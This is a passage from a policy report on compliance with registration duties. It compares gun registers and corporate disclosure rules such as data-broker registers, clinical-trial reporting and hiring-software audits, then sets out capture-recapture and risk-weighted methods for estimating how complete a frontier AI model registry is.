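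Connecticut was stricter about late applications. Connecticut Public's *Connecticut Will Accept Some Late Assault Weapons Registration Applications* (2014) reports that the state expected to accept 160 late gun applications, provided that the owners had signed them in front of a notary by 1 January. It planned to tell owners who had signed later how to dispose of their guns. An owner who applied a few days late could therefore lose a gun that the state would probably never have found otherwise.

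Waiting for the courts was also a reasonable choice for some owners. A federal judge struck down the Illinois ban in late 2024, and an appeals court upheld it in July 2026 (NPR Illinois, *Appeals court upholds Illinois’ ban on assault weapons, high-capacity magazines*, 2026). On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear challenges to similar bans in Connecticut and Cook County (AmmoLand, *Seventh Circuit Upholds Illinois AR-15 Ban*, 2026). An owner who decided in December 2023 to wait for a final answer would have waited well over two years. Owners of braced pistols who waited avoided registration entirely.

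The estimates of how many guns people owned could also be wrong, and the NSSF has an interest in showing that people ignore gun laws and that its members' products are popular. Connecticut's registrations provide a check on New York's coverage that doesn't rely on the NSSF. Connecticut has about 3.6 million residents, so its owners registered 14 guns per 1,000 people, compared with just over two in New York. If New Yorkers owned only as many assault weapons per head as Connecticut's residents registered, the state had about 270,000 of them and coverage was 16%. Excluding New York City, which already had its own ban, lowers the total to about 156,000. Coverage is then 28% if every registered gun came from the rest of the state, and lower if some came from the city.

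These figures assume that people in the two states own guns at similar rates. They also overstate New York's coverage, because they treat Connecticut's register as complete. Coverage in New York was therefore almost certainly low, although perhaps not as low as the widely quoted 4%. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of unregistered owners why they did not register, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall was defiance.

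### What went with higher coverage

The six cases can be used to check which explanations fit, but they are too few, and their denominators too uncertain, to prove why some registers did better than others.

Canada had the longest completed window and the highest coverage, but among the three states, New York gave owners the most time and had the lowest coverage. Most people seem to register close to the deadline, however far away it is. In Illinois, only 2,430 people registered in the first month, and the total almost doubled in the final week. GunsAmerica's *Of the 40 Million Pistol Braces In Circulation, Here’s How Many* gives a figure of 125,000 applications for braced pistols at the end of April, which suggests that about half came in the last month. Extra time may therefore add few registrations unless officials use it to explain the rules.

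Free and easy registration does not explain the differences between the states either. *Unenforceable Law Should Be Changed* (2015), an editorial in the local newspaper The Post-Journal, called registering in New York "free, and relatively simple to do." Connecticut had much higher coverage even though the Connecticut State Police's *Assault Weapon Certificate Application* (2013) required a sales record or a sworn statement that the owner had bought the gun legally. Difficult paperwork may still put people off. The Trace (2021) warned that applications could take more than a year to be approved in the federal system that braced pistols would enter.

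Tying registration to something owners want looks more important. Canadians could not lawfully sell or give away a long gun without registering it, so owners who had ignored the deadline had another reason to register later. New Zealand requires people to register their guns when they trade them or apply for a licence. Illinois owners could conveniently register through their existing card accounts, but they could keep the card without registering.

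New York's SAFE Act also required holders of handgun licences to recertify them regularly. By June 2018 the state police had received about 345,000 recertification applications, more than 14 times the number of people who had registered assault weapons. The comparison is not exact, because handgun licensees are a larger group and the state already had their names. Jacobs and Fuhr also found that the police approved practically every application without a background check and had not begun to trace licensees who failed to apply.

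One reason to register an assault weapon was to be able to keep using it. Joel Cramer, a Connecticut gun dealer who thought the law pointless, said he registered because otherwise he could not take his gun out of the house to shoot (Connecticut Public, *New Gun Law Poses New Questions About Those Who Break It*, 2014). He also feared losing his right to vote and to own any gun. An owner who never took the gun out had less to gain by registering.

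None of the three states searched systematically for unregistered guns. In Illinois, more than 80 county sheriffs said they would not enforce the ban, and registration was often lowest in rural counties. In White County, where the sheriff refused to check, 23 of more than 4,300 card holders registered. Opposition to the law could explain both the sheriff's position and the low number. Cook County's sheriff supported the law, yet fewer than 1% of the county's card holders registered, probably in part because of its older ban. His office said it would need to search a home or car to find an unregistered gun, and that warrants for this were very hard to get.

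PolitiFact found that most arrests under New York's SAFE Act took place in New York City, so the arrests gave gun owners elsewhere little reason to fear being caught. Connecticut could have used its records of background checks on people who had bought such rifles to find those who hadn't registered. Mike Lawlor, the state's top criminal justice official, suggested comparing those records with the register and writing to anyone missing from it, but ruled out an aggressive search. He said the aim was to have fewer of these guns in circulation, not a complete register.

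Court records confirm that Connecticut rarely punished these owners. *Case Statistics for Firearms-Related Offenses (Dispositions), 2015-2025* (Miller, 2026) lists 370 charges over 11 years against first-time offenders for possessing an assault weapon they had previously owned legally. It lists 52 guilty outcomes for such charges, or about five a year. Even on the NSSF's lower estimate, Connecticut had some 65,000 unregistered guns in 2014. A high risk of punishment therefore cannot explain the state's higher coverage, although owners deciding whether to register in 2013 did not know how lenient the state would be, and the law made failure to register a felony.

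Fear of confiscation is harder to measure. WTTW News reports that an Illinois legislator asked whether the state might later use the register to seize guns, and a police official replied only that the agency was "not aware of any intent to do so." Owners had some reason to doubt that the law's terms would last. In 2023 Connecticut extended its ban to older guns that the original law had exempted and gave their owners until 1 May 2024 to register, according to the governor's office in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Strengthening Gun Violence Prevention Laws* (2023). The owners kept their guns but lost an exemption they might have thought permanent.

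Canadian gun owners had less reason to fear confiscation when their register opened than owners in the three states did. Canada's register covered ordinary hunting rifles that people could still buy, while the states required owners to register a type of gun that legislators had just banned from sale as too dangerous. New Zealand falls between the two because its register covers ordinary guns, but the government had bought back and destroyed more than 50,000 newly banned ones only a few years earlier.

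Trust may therefore explain part of Canada's much higher coverage, but Canada also differed from the three states in licensing all gun owners, spending far more money and having no constitutional right to bear arms that opponents could invoke in court. Its coverage was high even though several provinces refused to prosecute people who had not registered.

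## How many companies registered when the law required it

The gun registers depended on private individuals, many of whom distrusted their government. AI developers are companies with lawyers, investors and customers, so duties that fall on organisations are a closer precedent. There is enough evidence to compare five such duties, which apply to data brokers, sponsors of clinical trials, American companies with undisclosed owners, New York City employers that use hiring software, and British government bodies that use algorithms. Some of these duties create a register, while others require an organisation to publish a document each time it runs a trial or uses a tool.

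### Data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people they don't deal with directly. Vermont set up the first American register of brokers in 2019, and California, Texas and Oregon have since created their own. Many brokers sell data about people all over the country, so a company on one state's register often needs to be on the others.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* describes how this Californian consumer group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, looked for missing brokers by comparing state registers. They combined the registers as they stood in April 2025, identified 750 separate broker groups, and counted how many were absent from each state's register.

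| State | Brokers registered elsewhere but not here | Remainder as a share of all 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 61% |
| Vermont | 309 | 59% |
| Oregon | 475 | 37% |
| Texas | 524 | 30% |

A broker can have a lawful reason to be missing from a registry, so these percentages are not coverage rates. A company that sells only Texans' data has no duty to register in California, and one that registered in Vermont in 2020 may have left the business. The states also define brokers differently. Texas, for example, covers only companies that get more than half their revenue from data they did not collect directly, or that earn money from such data on more than 50,000 people. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse therefore does not claim that any of the missing companies broke the law. Its *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), a letter from the two groups to Vermont's attorney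 general, describes the 309 brokers missing there as an apparent gap for the state to look into.

The count also errs in the other direction because it leaves out brokers that have never registered anywhere. Nobody knows how many of these there are, or how many of California's 291 missing brokers had a lawful reason not to register. If 100 of the 291 had one, 650 brokers should have registered and coverage was 71%. If there were also 200 brokers that should have registered but never did so in any state, coverage was 54%.

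California best shows the effect of enforcement. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) requires data brokers to register every January and pay a fee. A broker that misses the deadline owes $200 a day. According to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*, the agency began a sweep for unregistered brokers in 2024 and set up a dedicated strike force in late 2025. It also wrote to brokers and met business groups to explain the rules.

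The register has since grown steadily, by about 30% in little more than a year. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026) gives 459 brokers in spring 2025, over 540 that December and over 575 by February 2026. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports a record 581 in June, and its *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) gives a total above 600 a month later.

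Enforcement probably caused some of this rise. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026) notes that sign-ups increased steadily after the agency created the strike force. But some of the new entries may not be new brokers. The agency had also recently issued guidance on how companies with several trade names or subsidiaries should register, which could have led one group to file several entries.

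The fines themselves have been modest:

- National Public Data, a Florida company, stayed unregistered for more than 230 days and filed only after investigators contacted it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Florida Data Broker Fined $46,000 by California Privacy Watchdog* (2025) reports that the $46,000 fine was the maximum.
- S&P Global, the financial data company, missed the 2025 deadline by 313 days because of an administrative oversight and paid $62,600, according to Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* (2026). Its annual revenue is about $14 billion.
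- SalesIntel Research, which offers more than 200 million professional contacts, paid $36,400 for registering late, as CalPrivacy (2026) announced in September.

A broker considering only the money might still have chosen not to register. A full year's penalties come to $73,000, so with a fee of $6,000, registering is cheaper if the chance of being caught is above about 8%. WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026) reports that the agency voted in August 2026 to raise the fee to $9,500, which raises that threshold to about 13%. CalPrivacy has acted against a little over a dozen unregistered brokers, or around 5% of the 291 that the two campaign groups could not find on its register. The real risk was higher if many of the 291 had no duty to register. Even so, the fines look barely large enough to explain the growth by themselves. New York's penalty for unregistered AI developers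 is an even weaker deterrent, because the assessment there could far exceed a year's penalties.

Registration has meanwhile become more burdensome. Californians can now use a single state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), to tell every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers have had to process these requests since 1 August 2026. The penalty is $200 per request per day. Mondaq's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker that left 5,000 matching requests unprocessed for 45 days could owe $45 million. Although this gave brokers a reason to leave the register before August, the number registered rose, perhaps because the deletion duty also exposes companies that failed to register.

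CalPrivacy also penalises companies for incorrect entries. Its *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that the law does not distinguish between a mistake and a lie. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* list nine companies under the broker law between late November 2025 and the end of August 2026. Three of them had reportedly registered on time but given incorrect information, which they then corrected voluntarily. Fining a company that corrects its own entry may make others more careful, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

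### Clinical trials

A 1997 US law required drug companies, universities and government agencies that sponsor clinical trials to list their trials of drugs for serious diseases on a public register. The US government opened the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but the law had no penalty and many sponsors ignored it.

This changed in September 2004, when a group of leading medical journal editors, including those of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. From July 2005, a new trial had to be on a public register before it enrolled its first patient. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes this as a prerequisite for publication in any member journal. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

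Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on the register, counted 13,153 trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73% in five months. Over the same period, the share of the drug industry's entries that failed to name the treatment properly fell from 10% to 2%. The register had more than 40,000 trials by April 2007, and sponsors were adding over 200 a week.

This is the clearest effect of any measure in the five cases, and it required no inspectors or fines. Sponsors need journals to persuade doctors that a treatment works, and editors can check compliance by asking for a registration number. However, part of the jump was a one-time backlog of trials already under way. Nobody had counted the trials that should have been registered, so coverage can't be calculated from the increase. The condition also didn't affect sponsors willing to leave a trial unpublished, which is most tempting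 when the treatment has failed.

Congress addressed unpublished trial results in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to register them and post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whatever the results are. Clearer rules took effect in January 2017, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), of the University of Oxford, published the first full study of compliance with those rules. They downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and late for another 964, bringing the total to 64%. The rate of on-time reporting had not improved since July 2018.

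The denominator in this study is unusually good because every trial in it was already on the register. The 64% therefore measures whether known sponsors made a second filing and excludes trials that nobody registered. The equivalent for AI would be the share of registered developers that renew their statements, which could be high even if other developers remained unknown.

A missing result can also be lawful. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register are outside the law, including early safety trials and observational studies. The Oxford team's website, FDAAA TrialsTracker, names every overdue trial but omits many others because the law covers only a narrow subgroup, according to its page *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*.

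Companies complied better than other trial sponsors, although they have a motive to suppress unfavourable results. Martin Makary, then commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blamed them for doing so. According to the University of Oxford (2020), industry sponsors reported 50% of their trials on time, compared with 34% for universities, hospitals and similar bodies, and 31% for the US government. Sponsors that ran many trials reported 66% on time, while those that ran very few reported 21%. Most universities had no equivalent of a drug company's compliance department, and the researcher responsible for a trial may have moved to another job by the time the results were due. Large AI developers resemble the experienced sponsors in this respect, unlike university groups or start-ups registering for the first time.

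The FDA did not use its power to impose fines. The Oxford team estimated that the agency could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, and knew of no fine it had imposed. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, later found that the agency had never imposed one and had issued only five formal notices of non-compliance, although the notices usually got sponsors to comply. UAEM petitioned the agency to do more, including by publishing the warning letters that precede a formal notice, according to the agency's reply (FDA 2024). The agency agreed to publish the letters but declined to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

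Compliance may be improving slowly. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register, compared with 36% in the Oxford study. The two figures may not be comparable. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined, and a sample with more old trials would give sponsors longer to catch up. On 30 March the FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. The maximum fine had by then risen to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026).

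The law seems to have had an effect even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, many of them under no legal duty. It compares the 46% of those trials that had results on the register with 77% in an earlier study of trials covered by the law or a government funder's rules. Trials under a legal duty differ in other ways, such as having more commercial sponsors, so the duty may account for only part of the gap.

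One group of sponsors complied fully. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials supporting new psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 law. Sponsors had registered 65 of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for ten. They registered and posted results for all 41 later trials, usually posting the results within 30 days of the drug's approval. These sponsors needed the FDA's permission to sell a drug, and the law makes applicants certify that they have met the register's requirements. The FDA had much less influence over sponsors that weren't seeking its permission for anything.

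### Company ownership

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The act required most small American companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. Companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in sales were exempt, as were banks and other businesses that regulators already supervised.

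FinCEN opened the register on 1 January 2024. Based on state company records, it expected about 32.6 million existing companies to file within a year. Filing was free, and FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 preparing a report. A company that wilfully failed to file faced a penalty of $591 a day, and the people responsible could go to prison for up to two years.

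By 1 December 2024, a month before the deadline, FinCEN had received about 9.5 million reports, or 29% of the expected number. Many small businesses had never dealt with FinCEN and did not know they had to report. Others were waiting, either because they had a month left or because they hoped the courts would strike down the law. The 29% figure is not a fair guide to how many companies would have reported by January, because filings can surge just before a deadline. Gun owners in Illinois, for example, filed almost half of their registrations in the last week.

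The country never found out. On 3 December a federal judge in Texas suspended the law nationwide. Over the next three months, companies had to follow a remarkable series of changes:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | A Texas court suspends the duty to file |
| 23 December | An appeals court restores it, and FinCEN extends the deadline to 13 January |
| 26 December | Other judges of the same appeals court suspend it again |
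| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifts the suspension, but a second Texas order still blocks the duty |
| 18 February | The judge in the second case lifts that order, and FinCEN sets a deadline of 21 March |
| 2 March | The Treasury announces that it will not enforce the law against American companies |
| 21 March | FinCEN exempts all companies formed in the United States |

Companies that waited to file were never worse off than those that filed promptly, and companies that paid a lawyer to prepare a report in 2024 got nothing for it. Businesses may remember this the next time a contested law requires them to register. Something similar happened to owners of braced pistols.

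After the exemption, the requirement applied only to foreign companies registered to do business in an American state, which were well under 1% of the original number. This could make coverage look much better. If 12,000 such companies remain and 10,000 of them file, coverage rises from 29% to 83%, even though the government has lost its right to nearly all the information the law was written to collect.

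New York's AI register faces a similar risk, since the federal government opposes state AI laws and Congress may override them. But the register requires so little of so few companies that the main thing each would save by waiting is the assessment it has to pay. A developer that expects Congress to abolish the register might delay paying, but a developer with a public reputation would probably file and argue about the law later.

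### Hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in how it treats men and women and people of different races. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. There is no central register, so measuring compliance requires visiting employers' websites.

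For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but many may have had nothing to publish. Some employers don't use such software. Others use it in ways that the law does not cover, because the city's rules define a covered tool very narrowly. The software must produce a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer must do one of the following:

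- rely on that output alone;
- give it more weight than any other factor;
- use it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human decision.

Suppose two employers use the same program to score 1,000 applicants. One interviews only the 50 with the highest scores, so it must publish an audit. At the other, a recruiter gives equal weight to each applicant's score, experience and references, so that employer doesn't have to publish anything. An outsider who finds no audit on the second employer's website cannot tell whether it is exempt or has broken the law, and the employer itself decides whether it is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

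The true coverage depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which is unknown. The 18 audits would represent 9% coverage if 200 employers used one, but 60% if only 30 did.

Employers have a legal reason to read the law narrowly, because an audit showing that a program favours white applicants is useful evidence for anyone suing them for discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Most hiring software may reach that level, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law had never applied to it.

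The city did little to find out. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, but it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely complain because they rarely know that software has rejected them. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the department had received two complaints in the law's first two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

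The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff audited the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful, for the reasons above. Even so, such a large gap gives companies little reason to worry about enforcement.

### Public bodies

Governments also find it hard to register their own algorithms. In November 2021, the UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, including what each one does, what data it takes in and how much it influences decisions. The completed records go on a government website.

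Publication was voluntary at first, and very few bodies took part. In February 2023 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, launched its own register of automated tools in government, which it compiled largely from freedom of information requests and other public documents. The register listed more than 40 tools at launch, when the official site had only a handful.

In February 2024 ministers made the standard compulsory for central government departments, and later extended it to other national bodies that deal with the public. The requirement covers tools that interact directly with people or significantly influence decisions about them. It is government policy rather than a statute, and a department that ignores it faces no penalty. By late November the official site had only nine records, and *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had added one since the standard became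 compulsory. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, accepted that the public sector had not taken transparency seriously enough.

The government published new records within weeks. There were 33 by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, and more than 50 by the end of that year. Press coverage and pressure from Parliament apparently led to more records in two months than the compulsory rule had in nine, although officials may have been preparing some of them for a long time.

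The share of the government's algorithms that this represents is unknown. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% were using AI, typically for one or two purposes. That implies roughly 30 to 70 uses of AI among those bodies alone. Some of these would fall outside the standard, such as a tool that only sorts internal documents, but the standard also covers simpler algorithms that the survey left out.

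Departments had no profits to protect and little to lose from publishing most of these records. They were slow because nobody's job depended on completing the form, and because the officials who understood a tool were often not responsible for transparency. The US government's poor record on reporting its own clinical trials looks like the same problem.

### What raised coverage

The five cases measure different things, so their percentages cannot be ranked. But comparing them with the maximum penalties shows that the size of a fine is a poor predictor of compliance.

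| Duty | Filed | Compared with | Share | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California data brokers, April 2025 | 459 brokers | 750 brokers on any of the states' registers | 61% | $200 a day |
| US clinical trial results, September 2019 | 2,686 trials | 4,209 registered trials due to report | 64% (41% on time) | About $12,000 a day |
| US company ownership, December 2024 | 9.5 million companies | 32.6 million companies | 29%, a month before the deadline | $591 a day, and prison |
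| New York City hiring audits, 2024 study | 18 employers | 391 employers, not all of them covered | 5% | $1,500 per violation |
| UK algorithm records, January 2025 | 33 records | Unknown | Unknown | None |

**Access conditions** have the best evidence. Registrations of clinical trials rose by 73% in five months when journals made registration a condition of publication, and sponsors seeking approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs filed everything. In both cases the sponsor needed something from the organisation that was checking. The journals also avoided disputes about who was covered by requiring a registration number for every trial. A customer checking an AI model would first have to know whether it was above the threshold. No other case had such a condition. A New York employer can fill its vacancies without publishing an audit, and American companies could open for business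 without naming their owners to FinCEN.

A clear definition of who is covered makes every other measure easier. The Oxford researchers could name overdue trials because the 2017 rules let them work out from public data which trials were due. Nobody can do this for New York's employers. But a clear definition was not enough to get small companies to comply, because they first had to hear about the law. Most could then have learned from FinCEN's guide in a few minutes that they had to file. The few AI developers concerned all know about the law, and New York's thresholds for compute and revenue leave them less discretion than the hiring rules leave employers. However, outsiders often cannot see their compute and revenue figures.

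Active searching also seems to work, though the evidence is weaker. California's register grew by about 30% while the agency was looking for missing brokers, and National Public Data filed after investigators called. The FDA's few formal notices usually brought in the missing results. A search can also take little work. The two campaign groups compared public lists and found 291 brokers for California to check, and the Comptroller's staff mostly had to look at 32 companies more carefully than the city had.

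Of the possible causes, fines have the least evidence of a separate effect on registration. The FDA's maximum fine was about 60 times California's, but the agency never imposed a fine, so sponsors had no reason to fear one. California fines companies small amounts regularly and names them in press releases. S&P Global, which was fined $62,600, may mind the publicity more than the money. The effect of California's fines can't be separated from the effect of its searches for unregistered brokers, because the state agency can only fine brokers it has found.

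A regulator could learn more about the effect of reminders by sending them at different times. The FDA sent its reminders to all 2,200 sponsors and researchers on the same day, which left no similar group without a reminder for comparison. If it had written to half of them in March and the rest in September, comparing how many trial results each half posted over the summer would have shown what a letter achieves without a fine.

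## Estimating the coverage of a frontier AI registry

Most of the coverage rates for guns and companies depend on an estimate of how many guns or companies the law required to be registered. An AI registry needs a similar estimate for models. Its staff can make one by comparing the registry with a list that somebody else has compiled, and using the overlap to estimate how many models are on neither.

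### The two-list method

Biologists use this method to count fish. In an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a biologist catches seven fish, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If 40% of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first seven were probably about 40% of all the fish, so there are about 17 in total.

Suppose developers have registered 30 AI models. An independent list names 40 models above the same threshold, and 24 models are on both. The registry therefore contains 24 of the 40 models on the independent list, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all models, the 30 registered ones are 60% of the total:

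total = (registry × independent list) / overlap = (30 × 40) / 24 = 50

Coverage is 30/50, or 60%. The two lists together contain 46 different models, so the estimate implies that four are on neither. With numbers this small, chance affects the estimate somewhat. If 22 or 26 models happened to be on both lists, coverage would be 55% or 65%.

*Measuring the undercoverage of two data sources with a nearly perfect coverage* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2021) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. The population must stay the same while both lists are compiled, and neither list may contain duplicates or items that don't belong. Whoever compares the lists must match every item correctly. Being on one list must not change an item's chance of being on the other, and at least one list must have the same chance of including every item.

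Misjudging which models meet the threshold can change the coverage estimate a great deal. Outside estimates of training compute are rough, so some of the 40 models may be below the threshold. If ten of the unregistered models are below it, the independent list shrinks to 30, the estimated total falls to 37.5 and coverage rises to 80%. Matching errors usually lower the coverage estimate. If a developer registers models under internal code names and officials fail to recognise four of them, the overlap falls to 20 and coverage appears to be 50%. With a few dozen models, staff could resolve most of these cases by asking the developers.

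### When both lists favour well-known models

A bias that both lists share is harder to correct. A famous model is likely to be on any independent list, and its developer probably has lawyers who know about the registry, while an obscure model is likely to be missing from both the list and the registry. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimated total too small and the estimated coverage too high.

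The same 30, 40 and 24 could come from a population of 70 models, half of them well known:

| | All models | Registered | On the independent list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 35 | 23 | 35 | 23 |
| Little known | 35 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 40 | 24 |

The formula still gives 50 models and 60% coverage, but true coverage is 30/70, or 43%. Applying the formula to each row separately would give the right answer, 35 models in each. However, the estimate for little-known models depends on the only one on both lists. With two on both lists, the formula would give 17.5 instead of 35, and with none it would give no estimate.

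This bias has distorted official statistics. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) examines a US government estimate that police officers killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011. The estimate came from two official lists, which together recorded 5,324 of the killings. In 26 states, the compilers of one list found cases only through the media, and killings that make the news are probably more likely to be on the other list.

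Two lists alone cannot show how strong such a bias is. Lum and Ball therefore used measurements from studies of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, each of which had at least three lists. Most pairs of lists in those studies tended to record the same cases. If the American lists have a similar tendency, the estimated total rises to about 10,000, and the share of killings recorded by the two lists together falls from 72% to 53%.

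Their measure is an odds ratio, which also works for the AI example. Of the 30 registered models, 24 are on the independent list and six are not, so the odds of being on it are four to one. The simple formula assumes the same odds for unregistered models. Since 16 of those are on the independent list, it estimates that another four are not. In the population of 70, 24 models are on neither list, so the odds for registered models are six times as high as for unregistered ones. Lum and Ball's corrected total implies a ratio of about 2.4. With that ratio, nine or ten AI models would be on neither list and coverage would be about 54%.

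A registry office could publish this calculation for several ratios, giving a range such as 43% to 60% instead of a single figure. It could also look for a third list, which would let it estimate the bias from its own data. Better still, it could create a list without the bias by picking companies at random from records of large chip clusters and asking each one what it had trained. New York would first need access to those records.

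New York hardly needs the formula for its register of developers, because its staff can check a handful of companies by name. The formula could also mislead them. If the five best-known developers register and an independent list contains the same five, the formula gives coverage of 100%, even if a lesser-known sixth is missing from both.

### Independent lists of AI models

The most useful independent list is Epoch AI's public database. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, it contained 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. A model must have reliable documentation to qualify, and Epoch finds new ones by following the news, leading laboratories and benchmarks. It adds the most prominent models within days, but can take months to add others. The database therefore favours the models developers are most likely to register. The delay also breaks the assumption that the registry and the database cover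 the same population, unless officials compare only models at least several months old.

A larger version of Epoch AI's database lists 3,731 models but gives training compute for only 38% of them. It marks 521 models as having used, or possibly used, at least 10^23 operations. The thresholds in New York and the EU are far higher, so an official would start with a much shorter list but still have to decide many doubtful cases.

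Hugging Face is better for finding obscure developers because anyone can upload a model there. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site grew to more than 2 million public models in 2025. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) released the weekly download history of the site's models from June 2020 to August 2025. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks which models people fine-tune.

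However, Hugging Face doesn't have the weights of closed models. If most registered models are closed, few will also be on Hugging Face, and the formula will overestimate the total and underestimate coverage. It is best to use Hugging Face only to estimate the coverage of open-weight models, after removing the vast majority of its models, which are too small to need an entry.

Databases of AI incidents could provide a third list, but they have much the same bias as Epoch AI's. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that they depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, cautions that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes look worse in its counts because they report more.

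An estimate based on any of these sources covers only models that had some chance of becoming public, and an office should say so.

### Risk-weighted coverage

Ordinary coverage treats a missing model that can barely write an email as equal to one that can plan a cyberattack. Risk-weighted coverage gives each item a weight in proportion to the harm it could do:

risk-weighted coverage = total weight of registered items / total weight of all items that the law requires to be registered

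If every item has a weight of 1, this is the same as ordinary coverage.

Nobody can measure potential harm directly, so an office would need a substitute. Training compute is the obvious one, but it gives the largest runs a lot of weight. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations counts as much as 50 models trained with 10^25. A registry that included that one model could get a high coverage score even if dozens of others above the EU threshold were missing.

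Weighting developers by downloads instead of compute would rank them differently. theCUBE Research reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 55 times as often as those of Moonshot, a Chinese developer of some of the most prominent frontier models. Moonshot's absence from a registry would therefore barely lower a coverage estimate weighted by downloads. Downloads measure how widely a model has spread, while compute is a rough guide to what it can do. An office concerned about both would do better to report the two figures separately.

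The denominator must also match what the law requires to be registered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A registry containing all five would therefore have coverage below 50% if the denominator were all AI computing power. But much of the rest goes to uses that a frontier registry is not meant to cover, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

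A register of chip owners, rather than users, could cover most of the hardware with five entries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Ten developers and a thousand holders

Suppose a law requires ten developers to register and eight do. Ordinary coverage is 80%, but if those eight account for 97% of the training compute, risk-weighted coverage is 97%. This is a good result, because the government knows who is responsible for nearly all the largest models and has only two companies left to find.

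This assumes that risk is proportional to compute. The two missing developers might be the least careful, or might train models on dangerous biological data. If each unit of their compute carried ten times as much risk as the others', their weight would rise from 3 to 30, and risk-weighted coverage would be 97/127, or 76%.

Suppose one of the eight registered developers has published the weights of a model that turns out to be able to help people make biological weapons. A thousand people and companies have copies, the law requires each to register, and 50 do. Ordinary coverage is 5%, and weighting by ability doesn't change it because all the copies have the same abilities.

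Risk-weighted coverage could be even lower, because the danger also depends on who has a copy. Suppose ten of the thousand holders would misuse the model and none of the ten registers. If each of them has a weight of 1,000 and every other holder a weight of 1, the total weight is 10,990. The 50 registered holders account for less than 0.5% of that.

The same duty, with the same fine, works much better for developers than for holders because training a frontier model takes a lot of money, hardware and staff, all of which leave traces. A holder needs only the files and enough hardware to run them. Missing a few developers also matters less than missing a few holders. A government that knows eight of ten developers can supervise most frontier training, but knowing 950 of 1,000 holders doesn't prevent an attack by any of the other 50.

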